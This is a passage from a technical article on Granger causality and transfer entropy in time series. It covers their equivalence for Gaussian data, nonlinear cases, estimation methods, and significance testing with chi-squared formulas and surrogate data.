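The null hypothesis is that every β is zero, which reduces the larger regression to the smaller one. Because the regressions are nested in this way, an analyst can use a standard significance test to decide whether the lags of X belong. Estimating an equation of this form for every series at once gives a vector autoregression (VAR).

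The test gives a yes or no, but the econometrician John Geweke proposed a measure of size in 1982:

F(X→Y) = ln [var(η) / var(ε)]

This F differs from the F-statistic of a significance test, although the two rise and fall together. F can't be negative, because adding inputs never raises the smallest achievable error variance. If a third series Z might explain the link, both regressions include its past, as in conditional transfer entropy.

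Financial studies often use the test to see which markets lead others. *Granger Causality and Transfer Entropy for Financial Returns* (Syczewska and Struzik, 2015) describes how Malliaris and Urrutia applied it to daily index returns in six cities around the stock market crash of October 1987. They could not reject non-causality before the crash, but in the month of the crash they found causality in both directions between several pairs of markets, including New York and London. The test can therefore give different results for the same two markets in different periods.

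The standard test requires stationary series. Differencing is again the usual remedy, but Papana, Kyrtsou and colleagues, in *Identification of causal relationships in non-stationary time series with an information measure*, describe an exception for cointegrated pairs, which are two series that drift but keep a stable long-run relation. Their regressions need an extra term for the current deviation from that relation. Syczewska and Struzik also mention a method by Toda and Yamamoto that doesn't require deciding whether the series are cointegrated. It adds one extra lag for each time the series might need differencing, and tests only the coefficients on the original lags.

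### Why F equals 2T for Gaussian series

Granger noticed a link between his causality indices and mutual information for two Gaussian signals. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) later showed, in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, that if the series are jointly Gaussian, the Granger causality F(X→Y) is exactly twice the transfer entropy T(X→Y). Series are jointly Gaussian when any finite collection of their values has a multivariate Gaussian distribution.

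The proof starts from the entropy of n jointly Gaussian variables with covariance matrix Σ, where |Σ| is the determinant:

H = ½ ln|Σ| + ½n ln(2πe)

Let W be a list of past values, and write Σ(Y,W) for the joint covariance matrix of Yₜ₊₁ and W. The conditional entropy is the joint entropy minus the entropy of W:

H(Yₜ₊₁|W) = ½ ln [|Σ(Y,W)| / |Σ(W)|] + ½ ln(2πe)

A standard identity for determinants splits the numerator:

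|Σ(Y,W)| = |Σ(W)| × [var(Yₜ₊₁) − C Σ(W)⁻¹ Cᵀ]

Here C is the row of covariances between Yₜ₊₁ and the entries of W. The term in square brackets is the variance left over after a linear regression of Yₜ₊₁ on W. Calling it σ²(W), we get

H(Yₜ₊₁|W) = ½ ln σ²(W) + ½ ln(2πe)

Transfer entropy is the difference between two such entropies. In one, W is Y's past, so σ²(W) is var(η). In the other, W is both pasts, so σ²(W) is var(ε). The constants cancel:

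T(X→Y) = ½ ln var(η) − ½ ln var(ε) = ½F(X→Y)

The formula for the leftover variance holds for any distribution with finite variances, but the entropy formula requires Gaussian data. The equality between transfer entropy and Granger causality can therefore fail when the data are not Gaussian.

The same proof covers a response with several components if the determinants of the residual covariance matrices replace the two variances, as Geweke had proposed. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, compare this with summing the components' residual variances. The measure based on the sum is not equivalent to transfer entropy, and its value can change if one component is recorded in different units.

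### A worked example

Take the pair

Yₜ₊₁ = 0.5Yₜ + 0.5Xₜ + εₜ₊₁

where the values of X and ε are independent standard Gaussian draws. A forecaster who knows both pasts faces only ε, with variance 1. A forecaster who knows only Y's past also faces the unknown 0.5Xₜ, because Xₜ has not yet affected Y. That error variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. So F(X→Y) = ln 1.25 ≈ 0.223, and T(X→Y) ≈ 0.112 nats. In the other direction both are zero, because nothing predicts X.

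The equality also converts transfer entropy into squared error, which the logarithmic score alone could not do. For jointly Gaussian series,

var(ε) = var(η) e^(−2T)

so a transfer entropy of 0.112 nats means that X cuts the mean squared error by 20%.

For a pair like this one, with independent shocks and no influence from Y back to X, the 2009 paper by Amblard and Michel gives T = ½ ln(1 + c²σₓ²/σ²), where c is the coefficient on X, σₓ² is the variance of X and σ² is the noise variance. This formula is exact only if Y's past contains no information about Xₜ. Suppose instead that each value of X is 0.9 times the last plus a shock, scaled so that X still has variance 1. Y's past now contains some information about Xₜ, and F drops from 0.223 to 0.147 when the regressions include a long history of Y. With only one past value of Y, F is 0.161, which is higher because it includes information that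 older values of Y already contain.

As in the binary chain, a model of Y alone needs more lags than a joint model of the pair. In 2015 Barnett and Seth published a method that avoids this problem by deriving the forecast from Y's own past from the fitted joint model, instead of estimating it separately.

The equivalence also lets a forecaster see when a predictor helps. Stramaglia, Scagliarini and colleagues (2021) use it to calculate a "local" Granger causality at each time step. Transfer entropy is an average of log ratios, one for each step, and for Gaussian data each term is

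½F + η²/(2 var(η)) − ε²/(2 var(ε))

In the worked example, the term is 0.512 nats if the own-past forecast misses by 1 and the full forecast is exactly right, and −0.388 nats if the own-past forecast is exactly right and the full forecast misses by 1. The term's average can't be negative, but including X can still make the forecast worse at individual steps.

### Gaussian series have no nonlinear effects to find

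Transfer entropy captures nonlinear as well as linear dependence, so people often recommend it over Granger causality. This is no advantage for jointly Gaussian series, because their dependence is always linear. Barrett and colleagues prove this linearity for a stationary Gaussian process in which each value is some function f of the past plus a shock independent of the past. The conditional mean of one jointly Gaussian variable given others is always linear in them. Here the conditional mean given the past is f plus the shock's constant mean, so f must be linear.

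Transfer entropy and linear Granger causality can disagree even when each series is Gaussian by itself. For example, let X consist of independent standard Gaussian draws. Let the size of Yₜ₊₁ be the absolute value of another independent standard Gaussian draw, and let its sign be positive if |Xₜ| is above 0.674 and negative otherwise. Half of all draws exceed that threshold in size, so Y is also a standard Gaussian series with no memory. The linear F is zero because large positive and large negative values of X have the same effect on Y. The transfer entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, because X reveals the sign of Y. A forecast based on whether |Xₜ| exceeds the threshold would cut the squared error by nearly two-thirds. A forecaster could not tell from a histogram of each series that the linear test had missed this relationship.

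### Transfer entropy as a likelihood ratio

A forecaster whose data are not Gaussian may still have a plausible model for them. Barnett and Bossomaier extend the equivalence to such models. Suppose a model with parameters θ gives the probability (or density) of each next value, f(yₜ₊₁ | both pasts; θ). The average log-likelihood over n steps is

(1/n) Σ ln f(yₜ₊₁ | both pasts; θ)

The theorem requires that some θ gives the true probabilities (the model is well specified), that only one θ does so (the model is identifiable), and that long-run averages converge to expectations (the process is ergodic).

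At the true θ, the average log-likelihood converges to −H(Yₜ₊₁ | both pasts). At any other θ, it converges to a value lower by a Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true θ. The forecaster then refits the model, allowing only those θ for which X has no effect. The maximized average log-likelihood of this restricted model converges to −H(Yₜ₊₁ | Y's past), and the difference between the two maximized averages converges to T(X→Y).

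With linear regressions and Gaussian shocks, the gap is half of Geweke's F. The factor of 2 comes from the statistical convention of doubling the log-likelihood ratio. For series with a finite number of states, the model can be a table of transition probabilities, which requires no assumption about the form of the dependence beyond the history length. In both cases, a likelihood-ratio test of whether X belongs in the model is also a test for zero transfer entropy. The test statistic has a known approximate distribution in large samples, which the next section uses.

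If X helps predict Y, the restricted model must also contain the true distribution of Yₜ₊₁ given Y's past alone, a condition the theorem does not state. Otherwise the restricted model fits worse than it should, and the gap in fit between the full and restricted models converges to more than the transfer entropy. Full transition tables and linear Gaussian models with enough lags meet this condition, but many other models do not.

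### Does the equality extend to other distributions?

Schindlerova (2011), in *Equivalence of Granger Causality and Transfer Entropy*, looks for conditions on the data's distribution under which the equality still holds, so that the linear test, which takes less computation, could replace transfer entropy. According to Syczewska and Struzik, Schindlerova derives the equality for the multivariate log-normal, generalised normal and Weinman exponential distributions, still using linear Granger causality.

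Jafari-Mamaghani and Tyrcha (2014) object in *Transfer Entropy Expressions for a Class of Non-Gaussian Distributions* that such results do not carry over to non-Gaussian data, because the linear models behind F are not valid for it.

If X and Y are jointly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms are jointly Gaussian, F = 2T holds exactly for regressions on the logarithms but not for regressions on the original values. Transfer entropy is the same in both cases because taking logarithms loses no information, but F changes. Suppose ln Yₜ₊₁ and ln Xₜ each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and neither series has any memory. Then 2T is 0.288, but F on the original values is only 0.154, so a forecaster who doesn't take logarithms would measure about half of the effect.

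F can also be too large. Jafari-Mamaghani and Tyrcha derive transfer entropy for certain multivariate exponential, logistic, Pareto and Burr distributions, which are common models for skewed or heavy-tailed data. In all four it depends only on the number of variables and on one parameter, α. With one past value of each series, it works out as

T = ln [(α+2)/(α+1)] − 1/(α+2)

For α = 3, T is 0.023 nats, so 2T is 0.046. For the simplest Pareto distribution with α = 3, the linear F is 0.065, which is 40% more than 2T. The conditional mean is linear, so the regressions have the right form. The two values differ because the errors are not Gaussian and their spread depends on the past.

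These examples support the objection for the linear test as people usually run it. The extension is safe when a known transformation makes the series jointly Gaussian and the forecaster applies it before running the regression.

### Is transfer entropy a nonlinear Granger causality?

Transfer entropy and Granger causality can differ even when the relation between X and Y is linear, and transfer entropy can miss relations that the linear Granger test finds. The common description of transfer entropy as a nonlinear extension of Granger causality is therefore slightly misleading.

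The description fits best when Y depends on the square of X. Amblard and Michel's review gives such an example, which with particular numbers is

Yₜ₊₁ = 0.5Yₜ + 0.5Xₜ² + εₜ₊₁

where X and ε are again independent standard Gaussian draws. X is as often negative as positive, so it has no correlation with its square, and F is zero. But the distribution of Yₜ₊₁ clearly depends on Xₜ, so the transfer entropy is positive. The variance of 0.5Xₜ² is 0.5, so a forecaster who uses X² can cut the error variance from 1.5 to 1.

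Comparing regressions with and without X² gives ½ ln 1.5 = 0.203 nats. The true transfer entropy is somewhat lower. Without X², the error combines ε with a squared Gaussian, so it is not Gaussian and has lower entropy than a Gaussian variable with the same variance. The unstated condition fails in this example.

F is zero here only because X is symmetric around zero. If X had a mean of 1, larger values of X would usually have larger squares, and the linear F would be 0.511. A linear test therefore often detects a curved relation, though not its shape. It misses the relation when the rising and falling parts of the curve cancel out.

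The description is less helpful when X affects only the spread of Y. Let X be a fair coin. After tails, Yₜ₊₁ is uniform between −1 and 1, and after heads it is uniform between −2 and 2. The mean of Yₜ₊₁ is zero either way, so X does not cause Y in mean. Linear F is zero, and a nonlinear regression for the mean would find no effect either. But the transfer entropy is 0.216 nats, almost twice the 0.112 nats of the linear example, even though X reduced the squared error by 20% there and does not reduce it here.

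X therefore doesn't improve a point forecast scored by squared error, but it helps a great deal with a forecast interval. Without X, the interval from −1.6 to 1.6 contains the next value 90% of the time overall, but 100% of the time after tails and only 80% after heads. With X, the forecaster can use ±0.9 after tails and ±1.8 after heads, and each interval will contain the next value 90% of the time.

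Financial returns often behave like this, with calm and turbulent periods but little predictability in the mean. Econometricians model the changing variance with ARCH and GARCH models, which predict the size of the next shock from the sizes of recent ones, and they have separate tests for causality in variance. Barnett and Bossomaier write that it may be far from clear how to define a Granger-like statistic for such models, and suggest using the likelihood ratio. Syczewska and Struzik reply that econometricians already fit a GARCH-type model and apply the Granger measure to its residuals. In the coin example, a linear regression on the residuals would still find nothing. It would have to use their squares, for which F is 0.286. The likelihood ratio doesn't require choosing between the residuals and their squares, but it requires a model in which X can affect the variance.

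Linear Granger causality can also be nonzero when transfer entropy is zero. Barnett and colleagues repeat a claim from earlier work that a nonzero Granger causality always implies a nonzero transfer entropy, but this is false for the linear measure if Y depends nonlinearly on its own past. Suppose that at each step Y moves from its current value Yₜ to 1 − 2|Yₜ| with probability 0.8, and otherwise takes a new value drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Let Xₜ = |Yₜ|. Yₜ determines Xₜ, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is zero. The linear Granger causality is nonzero because Y's expected next value is a linear function of Xₜ but is uncorrelated with Y's past values.

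The linear test gives the opposite result. Yₜ₊₁ has no correlation with any earlier value of Y, because positive and negative values of the same size lead to the same forecast, so the regression on Y's past explains nothing. Adding Xₜ supplies the missing term and cuts the error variance by 64%, so F is 1.02. A forecaster could conclude that X drives Y, when the fault is in the model of Y's own past.

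The claim does hold if the best forecast from Y's own past is linear. If the transfer entropy from X to Y is also zero, the best forecast from both pasts is that same linear forecast, so X's past can't improve it.

The linear test is therefore narrower than transfer entropy. It checks only whether X improves a linear forecast of the mean that uses linear terms in Y's past. This suits a forecaster committed to a linear model, for whom |Yₜ| is a useful input, but not one who plans to fit a more flexible model or predict a whole distribution.

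### Other nonlinear Granger tests

Transfer entropy is one of several ways to go beyond the linear test. Another is to keep comparing squared errors but allow a wider class of forecasting functions, such as the polynomial (Volterra) filters and kernel methods mentioned in Amblard and Michel's review. These methods can detect the dependence on X², but because they forecast the mean, they can't detect the effect of the coin, which changes only the spread. Their results also depend on which functions the analyst allows.

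The best-known test of whole distributions in economics comes from Hiemstra and Jones (1994), who modified an earlier proposal by Baek and Brock. It takes pairs of moments in the record where Y's recent past was nearly the same, and calculates the share in which Y's next values were also nearly the same. It then recalculates that share using only the pairs where X's recent past was nearly the same too. If the share changes, X is judged to Granger-cause Y.

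Diks and Panchenko (2006) showed that the shares of matching pairs can differ even if X adds no information, and that the probability of a false positive may approach 100% as the sample grows. For example, suppose Y always moves from 0 to 1, and from 1 it moves to 0 or stays with equal probability. Let X be 0 whenever Y is 0, and the result of a separate coin toss whenever Y is 1. X adds nothing to a forecast that already uses Y, so the transfer entropy is zero. Yet among pairs of moments with the same value of Y, the next values of Y agree 60% of the time, and among pairs with the same values of both Y and X, they agree 67% of the time. X's values match more often when Y is 0, which is when Y's next value is certain, so requiring X to match favors the moments when Y is easier to predict.

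The logarithm of the ratio of these two shares is a version of transfer entropy that uses Rényi entropy of order 2 instead of Shannon entropy. Syczewska and Struzik, citing Jizba and colleagues, report that Rényi transfer entropy can be negative, unlike Schreiber's version.

Diks and Panchenko fixed the problem by comparing probabilities separately around each value of Y's past and then averaging the differences. The average is zero if X adds no information. It can also be zero if positive and negative differences cancel, so the test may miss some real dependence. They applied the test to returns and trading volume for the Standard and Poor's index, and found weaker evidence that volume Granger-causes returns than with the Hiemstra-Jones test.

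Papana and colleagues propose using conditional transfer entropy on the rank order of recent values for nonstationary series, as an alternative to differencing or cointegration models. Ranks within a short window change little when the series drifts slowly, but they discard the size of the movements.

### The case for the linear test

The linear test has practical advantages over transfer entropy. Barnett and colleagues stress that transfer entropy can be very difficult to estimate without a model, whereas the theory of linear regression is well understood and its test statistics have known distributions in large samples.

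Linear regression also needs much less data than a full probability table. With five past values of each series, the larger regression has ten slopes, a constant and an error variance to estimate, while the full table for two binary series has 1,024 probabilities. If the true relation is close to linear, the regression will detect it in records far too short to estimate the table.

Barnett and Bossomaier note that a linear VAR can represent almost any stationary process, though it may need many lags. Being able to represent a process does not make the VAR a good model of it. If a selection criterion selects a high number of lags, they suggest treating this as a possible sign that the process is nonlinear, has changing variance or has very long memory.

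Finally, Geweke showed how to split F by frequency, so that a forecaster can see whether X helps to predict slow swings in Y or rapid fluctuations. For a pair in which X affects Y but not the reverse, and the shocks are independent, the measure at frequency ω is

f(ω) = ln [power of Y at ω / (power of Y at ω − the part due to X)]

The average of f(ω) over all frequencies is F. In the worked example with X as independent draws, f(ω) is 0.223 at every frequency. With the slow version of X, the average is 0.147, but f(ω) is 1.75 for the slowest movements and 0.013 for the fastest. Barnett and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian equivalence could provide a basis for similarly decomposing transfer entropy by frequency.

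## Estimating transfer entropy and testing whether it is zero

Unlike the linear Granger test, transfer entropy in its general form requires the probability of every possible next value given every combination of past values, and a forecaster has to estimate all these probabilities from one record.

### Why estimation is hard

Suppose Y has a possible states, X has b, and both histories have length k. Then there are aᵏbᵏ possible pairs of histories. With six states per series, there are 36 pairs for k = 1, 1,296 for k = 2 and 46,656 for k = 3. A record of 1,000 observations misses many of the pairs at k = 2 and nearly all of them at k = 3.

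The resulting errors don't cancel out. An estimate based on observed frequencies is the transfer entropy of those frequencies, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if, for each past of Y, the next values of Y have exactly the same frequencies whatever X's past was, and random variation almost always prevents an exact match. In the extreme case, the histories are so long that each pair of X and Y histories occurs only once. Each pair then seems to determine Y's next value, so the estimate equals all the uncertainty that Y's own past leaves about that value, even if X is a list of coin tosses.

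### Counting in bins

For series with only a few states, the simplest method is the plug-in estimator, which counts how often each combination of states occurs and uses the observed proportions as the probabilities in the definition. For a continuous series, one first divides the range of values into bins. Finer bins keep more detail but multiply the number of combinations.

Coarse bins cause an error that no amount of data removes. Let Y be a Gaussian autoregression with coefficient 0.9, and let X be the absolute value of Y. X adds nothing to a forecast from Y, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is zero. Suppose we record only whether Y is positive and whether X is above its median. Binned X then helps predict the next sign of Y, because it retains some information about Y's distance from zero, which binned Y lacks, and Y is less likely to change sign when it is far from zero. With k =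 l = 1, the transfer entropy between the binned series is about 0.07 nats. A significance test on a long record will correctly find that this is not zero, but a forecaster who has the original values of Y gains nothing from X.

Finer bins are not a dependable cure. Barnett and Bossomaier warn that estimates from simple binning may not even approach the correct value steadily.

*Transfer Entropy Estimation and Directional Coupling Change Detection in Biomedical Time Series* (Lee, Nemati and colleagues, 2012) compared fixed bins with adaptive partitioning and a kernel method, described below, on short series of 50 to 200 points with heavy-tailed noise. Adaptive partitioning splits the space of the next value, Y's past and X's past into eight equal cubes, uses a chi-squared test to check whether the points fall evenly among them, and splits again wherever they do not, so the cubes are smaller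 where the points are more crowded.

As the simulated coupling grew stronger, the kernel method detected the increase first. In recordings from 14 newborn lambs, before and after a drug that makes breathing more sensitive to oxygen and carbon dioxide, only adaptive partitioning detected the stronger effect of carbon dioxide. Lee and colleagues conclude that fixed bins are too primitive for such data, even when the values are replaced with their ranks. Their experiments tested detection of a change in coupling, so they don't show which method gives the most accurate value.

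### Symbolic transfer entropy

Staniek and Lehnertz proposed symbolic transfer entropy in 2008. It replaces each short run of values with the rank order of those values, then applies the plug-in estimator to the resulting symbols.

Take the series 1, 2, 3, 6, 5, 4 and runs of two values. The runs are (1,2), (2,3), (3,6), (6,5) and (5,4). The first three rise (U) and the last two fall (D), so the symbols are U, U, U, D, D. The entropy of the symbols is

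−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.971 bits

The series 1, 2, 3, 6, 5, 4 contains four overlapping runs of three values, and the rank order of each run is its symbol. The runs (1,2,3) and (2,3,6) have the same symbol, while (3,6,5) and (6,5,4) each have their own. The three distinct symbols therefore have frequencies of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits.

Estimating transfer entropy also requires the transitions between symbols. With runs of two, they are U→U, U→U, U→D and D→D. After a rise, the next symbol is another rise two times out of three, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. After a fall, there is none in this tiny sample. The average uncertainty over the four transitions is ¾ × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, and no predictor can have a higher estimated transfer entropy.

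Yet a series of coin tosses would reach this maximum a quarter of the time. This happens whenever the two tosses before the U→U transitions match and the toss before U→D differs, because the tosses then appear to explain every transition.

Taking logarithms doesn't change the ranks, so the forecaster need not decide whether to transform the data. Extreme values also have little influence. For example, the series 1, 2, 3, 600, 5, 4 gives the same symbols as the original series. But with runs of two, the measure concerns only whether Y will rise or fall, so it suits forecasting Y's direction better than forecasting its value.

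Symbols can also depend on their own past when the values do not. In a series of independent continuous draws, a rise is followed by a fall with probability 2/3, because a value that has just risen is probably high. After two rises, the probability is 3/4. One past symbol is therefore too short a baseline even for a series of independent values.

The run length is a compromise. A run of m values has m! possible rank orders, which is 6 for m = 3, 24 for m = 4 and 120 for m = 5.

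### Kernels and nearest neighbours

Kernel estimators avoid bins by centering a smooth function, the kernel, on each data point and adding up these functions to estimate the density. The transfer entropy estimate is the average log ratio of the estimated densities. It depends on the width of the kernel, called the bandwidth, because narrow kernels make the estimate noisy and wide ones smooth out structure in the data.

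In *Transfer Entropy for Nonparametric Granger Causality Detection*, Diks and Fang (2017) scale each series to a standard deviation of 1 and use a bandwidth of C n^(−2/7) for n observations. They try C = 4.8 and C = 8, which give bandwidths of 0.67 and 1.11 standard deviations at n = 1,000. This is a large difference for a setting that theory does not fix.

Nearest-neighbour estimators adapt the resolution to the data. Shahsavari Baboukani, Graversen and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Conditional Transfer Entropy in Time Series using Mutual Information*, use the best-known one, by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. Each moment in the record becomes a point whose coordinates are Y's next value, Y's past and X's past. The estimator finds the distance from each point to its K-th nearest neighbour. Within that distance, it counts the moments with

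- a similar past of Y (n₁)
- a similar past of Y and a similar next value (n₂)
- similar pasts of both series (n₃)

The estimate is

T = ψ(K) + average of [ψ(n₁+1) − ψ(n₂+1) − ψ(n₃+1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. Each term is therefore roughly ln[(K/n₃) / (n₂/n₁)]. The share K/n₃ is how often similar pasts of both series led to a similar next value, and n₂/n₁ is how often similar pasts of Y alone did. This is the log ratio in Schreiber's definition, with counts of neighbours in place of probabilities.

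The method assumes continuous data, so rounded prices with many repeated values can cause problems. Unlike the plug-in estimate, its estimate can be negative. Its main weakness is that with more coordinates, even the nearest neighbours are far away and no longer have similar pasts. Shahsavari Baboukani and colleagues note that accuracy falls as one conditions on more variables, and *ATEMPO* (Andrews, Kontras and colleagues, 2026) reports that the required sample size grows exponentially.

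### The Gaussian formula

For jointly Gaussian series, the estimate is half of Geweke's F, which needs far less data than a full probability table.

Even so, a record can be too short when the forecaster conditions on many other series. Aste and Di Matteo (2017), in *Sparse Causality Network Retrieval from Short Time Series*, simulated 100 linear series with up to five lags. Including present values, this gives 600 variables and a covariance matrix with 180,300 distinct entries. Computing conditional transfer entropy requires inverting this matrix, which can turn small errors in its entries into very large ones.

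They compared three remedies. Ridge estimation shrinks the entries of the inverse, the graphical lasso sets many of them to zero, and their own method, LoGo, inverts small groups of strongly correlated variables and joins the results. With fewer observations than variables, LoGo recovered the true links best, followed by the graphical lasso and then ridge. The simulated links were sparse, about one per series, which favours LoGo and the graphical lasso because both assume sparsity.

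### Neural and diffusion estimators

Neural estimators replace counting with training. Many rely on a formula by Donsker and Varadhan, in which the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the highest value that any function f can reach:

D(p‖q) = max over f of {E_p[f] − ln E_q[e^f]}

A neural network represents f and is trained to maximize the value in braces. In *TREET*, Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter (2024) write transfer entropy as the difference between two such divergences, one with X's past and one without, and train a transformer for each. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value for stationary, ergodic series, assuming that training finds the best network. The theorem does not give the error for a series of a given length.

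TREET was tested on a communication channel whose noise partly repeats after 100 steps. The task was to find the channel's capacity, which is the highest transfer entropy that any input can achieve. With a window of 130 steps, TREET's error was 5.0%, against 17.8% for an older estimator based on a recurrent network. With a window of 90 steps, too short to include the repetition, TREET's flexible network could not make up for the missing history. Its error rose to 26.9%, compared with 15.3% for the older estimator.

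Luxembourg and colleagues also analysed the sleep apnea recording from which Schreiber took his data. They found more transfer from breath to heart than from heart to breath at every history length they tried, the opposite of Schreiber's result. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Luxembourg and colleagues used longer histories and a definition that includes X's present value, which Schreiber's excludes. But the disagreement shows that even the direction with the larger transfer can depend on the definition, histories and estimator.

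Diffusion-based estimators add random noise to Y's next value and train a network to predict that noise, both with and without X's past as an input. If X is informative, the two predictions differ, and a weighted average of their squared difference over all noise levels equals the transfer entropy. *TENDE* (2025) introduced this method for transfer entropy and reports higher accuracy than earlier neural estimators on synthetic benchmarks. Training still takes a lot of computation, and the paper leaves nonstationary series to future work. Andrews and colleagues point out that TENDE must be refitted for every choice of history lengths. Their version covers all of them in one fit, with a mean relative error of 8.3% on synthetic systems, the lowest of the methods they compared.

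A squared difference cannot be negative, so errors in training can also push a diffusion estimate above zero when there is no transfer. As with the simpler estimators, the forecaster needs to know how large an estimate would arise by chance alone.

### The chi-squared test and the expected bias

For the plug-in estimator, Barnett and Bossomaier give the answer for large samples. If the true transfer entropy is zero, 2N times the estimate in nats tends to a chi-squared distribution with

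d = (a − 1)aᵏ(bᵏ − 1)

degrees of freedom, where N is the number of observed transitions. The formula is a count of extra parameters. The full table has aᵏbᵏ pairs of histories, each with a − 1 free probabilities, since the last one follows from the others. Without X there are only aᵏ histories. The difference between (a − 1)aᵏbᵏ and (a − 1)aᵏ is d. If X has its own history length l, then bˡ replaces bᵏ.

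The expected bias follows directly. A chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom is the sum of d squared standard Gaussian variables, each with a mean of 1, so its mean is d. Then 2N × E[estimate] ≈ d, and

E[estimate] ≈ d/(2N) nats

| States per series | k | d | Expected estimate at N = 1,000 with no transfer, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 5 | 992 | 0.496 |
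| 6 | 1 | 150 | 0.075 |
| 6 | 2 | 6,300 | 3.150 |

With six states and k = 1, the expected estimate for unrelated series is 0.075 nats, nearly as much as the 0.082 nats of real transfer in the binary chain. The large-sample theory fails in the last row, where the value is impossible because the transfer entropy to a six-state series can't exceed ln 6, or 1.79 nats.

The formula can also fail less visibly. Bongiorno and Challet (2022), in *Statistical Inference of Lead-Lag at Various Timescales Between Asynchronous Time Series*, compared p-values from the formula with p-values from shuffled data. The two agreed with two to four states and 10,000 observations. With three states and only 100 observations, the formula gave p-values that were too small, and so too many false positives.

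The 5% critical value of chi-squared is 5.99 for d = 2 (two states) and 179.6 for d = 150 (six states). At N = 1,000, an estimate must therefore exceed 0.003 nats with two states and 0.090 nats with six to be significant. Extra states reduce power, the probability of detecting a real effect. Detecting a true transfer entropy of 0.01 nats with 80% power takes about 480 observations with two states and about 2,400 with six. Finer bins are worthwhile only if they reveal enough additional transfer to offset the lost power.

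When symbols come from overlapping runs, d must be counted differently. Two neighbouring runs of three share two values, so only three of the six rank orders can follow any given one. This reduces d from 150 to 6 × 2 × 5 = 60, and the expected bias at N = 1,000 from 0.075 to 0.030 nats. The correction is still approximate, because each symbol depends on more of the past than the one symbol before it.

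For the Gaussian formula, d is the number of lags of X. With five lags and N = 1,000, the expected bias is 0.0025 nats, compared with 0.496 nats for the binary table.

The test assumes that the model includes enough of Y's past. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) reports that autocorrelation inflates the false positive rate of the chi-squared and F tests. If the residuals from predicting Y from its past are still autocorrelated, and X is autocorrelated too, neighbouring observations provide much of the same evidence, but the formula treats them as independent.

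Bongiorno and Challet also derive a test of whether one candidate is better than another. It subtracts the difference in expected biases from the difference between the two estimates, then divides by the standard error. The bias correction matters if the candidates have different numbers of states. For a binary response with k = 1 and N = 1,000, a useless predictor has an expected estimate of 0.005 nats if it has six states and 0.001 nats if it has two. In their simulations, the test became reliable above about 1,000 observations.

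### Surrogate data and effective transfer entropy

When no formula is available, we can generate many artificial versions of X, called surrogates, that have no link to Y, and estimate the transfer entropy from each. If the real estimate exceeds nearly all of the surrogate estimates, chance is an unlikely explanation. *Plant-wide fault and disturbance screening using combined transfer entropy* (2019) gives 19 surrogates as the minimum for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The real estimate must exceed all 19, which would happen by chance only one time in 20.

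The surrogates should differ from the real X only in their link to Y. *JIDT* explains that shuffling the values of X is not valid if the estimator uses more than one past value of X, because shuffling also breaks up X's histories. Valid methods include moving whole histories of X to different times and rotating the series by cutting it at a random point and swapping the two parts. Rotation keeps X's autocorrelation, except where the two parts join.

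*JIDT* permits plain shuffling when l = 1, but this is safe only if the baseline includes enough of Y's past. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* explains that otherwise shuffling removes X's autocorrelation and produces the same excess of false positives as the formula. Rotation is the better default for a stationary series.

Marschinski and Kantz used surrogates to correct the estimate itself. Their effective transfer entropy is

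T_eff(X→Y) = T(X→Y) − average T(shuffled X→Y)

With six states, k = 1 and N = 1,000, shuffled series give an average estimate of about 0.075 nats. Subtracting this average from a raw estimate of 0.095 nats leaves about 0.020. This correction makes estimates with different numbers of bins easier to compare.

With no transfer, the effective transfer entropy is still positive about half the time, so a positive value alone is not evidence of a link. In the six-state example, its standard deviation under the null hypothesis is √(2d)/(2N) = 0.009 nats, so a value of 0.020 is noteworthy but 0.010 is not. The software library described in *infomeasure-rs* (2026) averages over many surrogates and reports a standard error for that average. Using more surrogates reduces this standard error but not the sampling error in the original estimate.

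### How well resampling works

Diks and Fang compared five resampling methods, using the kernel estimator with 999 surrogates per test and 500 simulated records per setting. One method rotates X, and another rotates X and Y separately. The other three are bootstraps, which resample Y's past and then draw X's past and Y's next value separately from their estimated distributions given Y's past. In the bootstrap samples, X can still depend on Y's past but gives no further information about Y's next value, as the null hypothesis requires. Rotation removes all dependence between the series.

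The table gives results at the 5% level for the method that rotates only X. The false positives come from tests in the wrong direction, with the coefficient raised from 0.1 to 0.4.

| Effect of Xₜ on Yₜ₊₁ | C | False positives | Detected, n = 200 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.1Xₜ | 4.8 | 4–7% | 19% | 35% | 54% | 75% |
| Adds 0.1XₜYₜ | 4.8 | 3–6% | 14% | 34% | 61% | 88% |
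| Variance is 1 + 0.1Xₜ² | 4.8 | 2–7% | 23% | 35% | 50% | 60% |
| Variance is 1 + 0.1Xₜ² | 8 | 8–11% | 29% | 55% | 77% | 98% |

With 500 records, chance can move a true rate of 5% by about two points either way, so the false positive rates are acceptable except in the last row. The wider bandwidth there detects many more real effects but also gives too many false positives.

The choice of resampling method made little difference. At n = 1,000, all five methods detected the linear effect between 53% and 54% of the time. The bootstraps had slightly more accurate false positive rates. In the setting of the last row at n = 500, the false positive rate was 11% for rotating X and 7% for the best bootstrap.

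For the linear process in the first row, the usual large-sample formula gives the linear Granger test with one lag a power of about 29%, 61%, 89% and 99% at the four sample sizes. The transfer entropy test is more general, but it needs roughly twice as much data or more to reach the same power. However, the linear test has almost no power against the effect in the second row, so a forecaster who expects such effects can't rely on it.

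In *A Consistent Nonparametric Test for Granger Non-Causality Based on the Transfer Entropy* (2020), Diks and Fang replace transfer entropy with its first-order Taylor expansion near the null hypothesis. Like transfer entropy, this quantity is never negative and is zero only when X does not Granger-cause Y. They can derive its large-sample distribution, which they could not do for the kernel estimate of transfer entropy.

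### Screening many pairs

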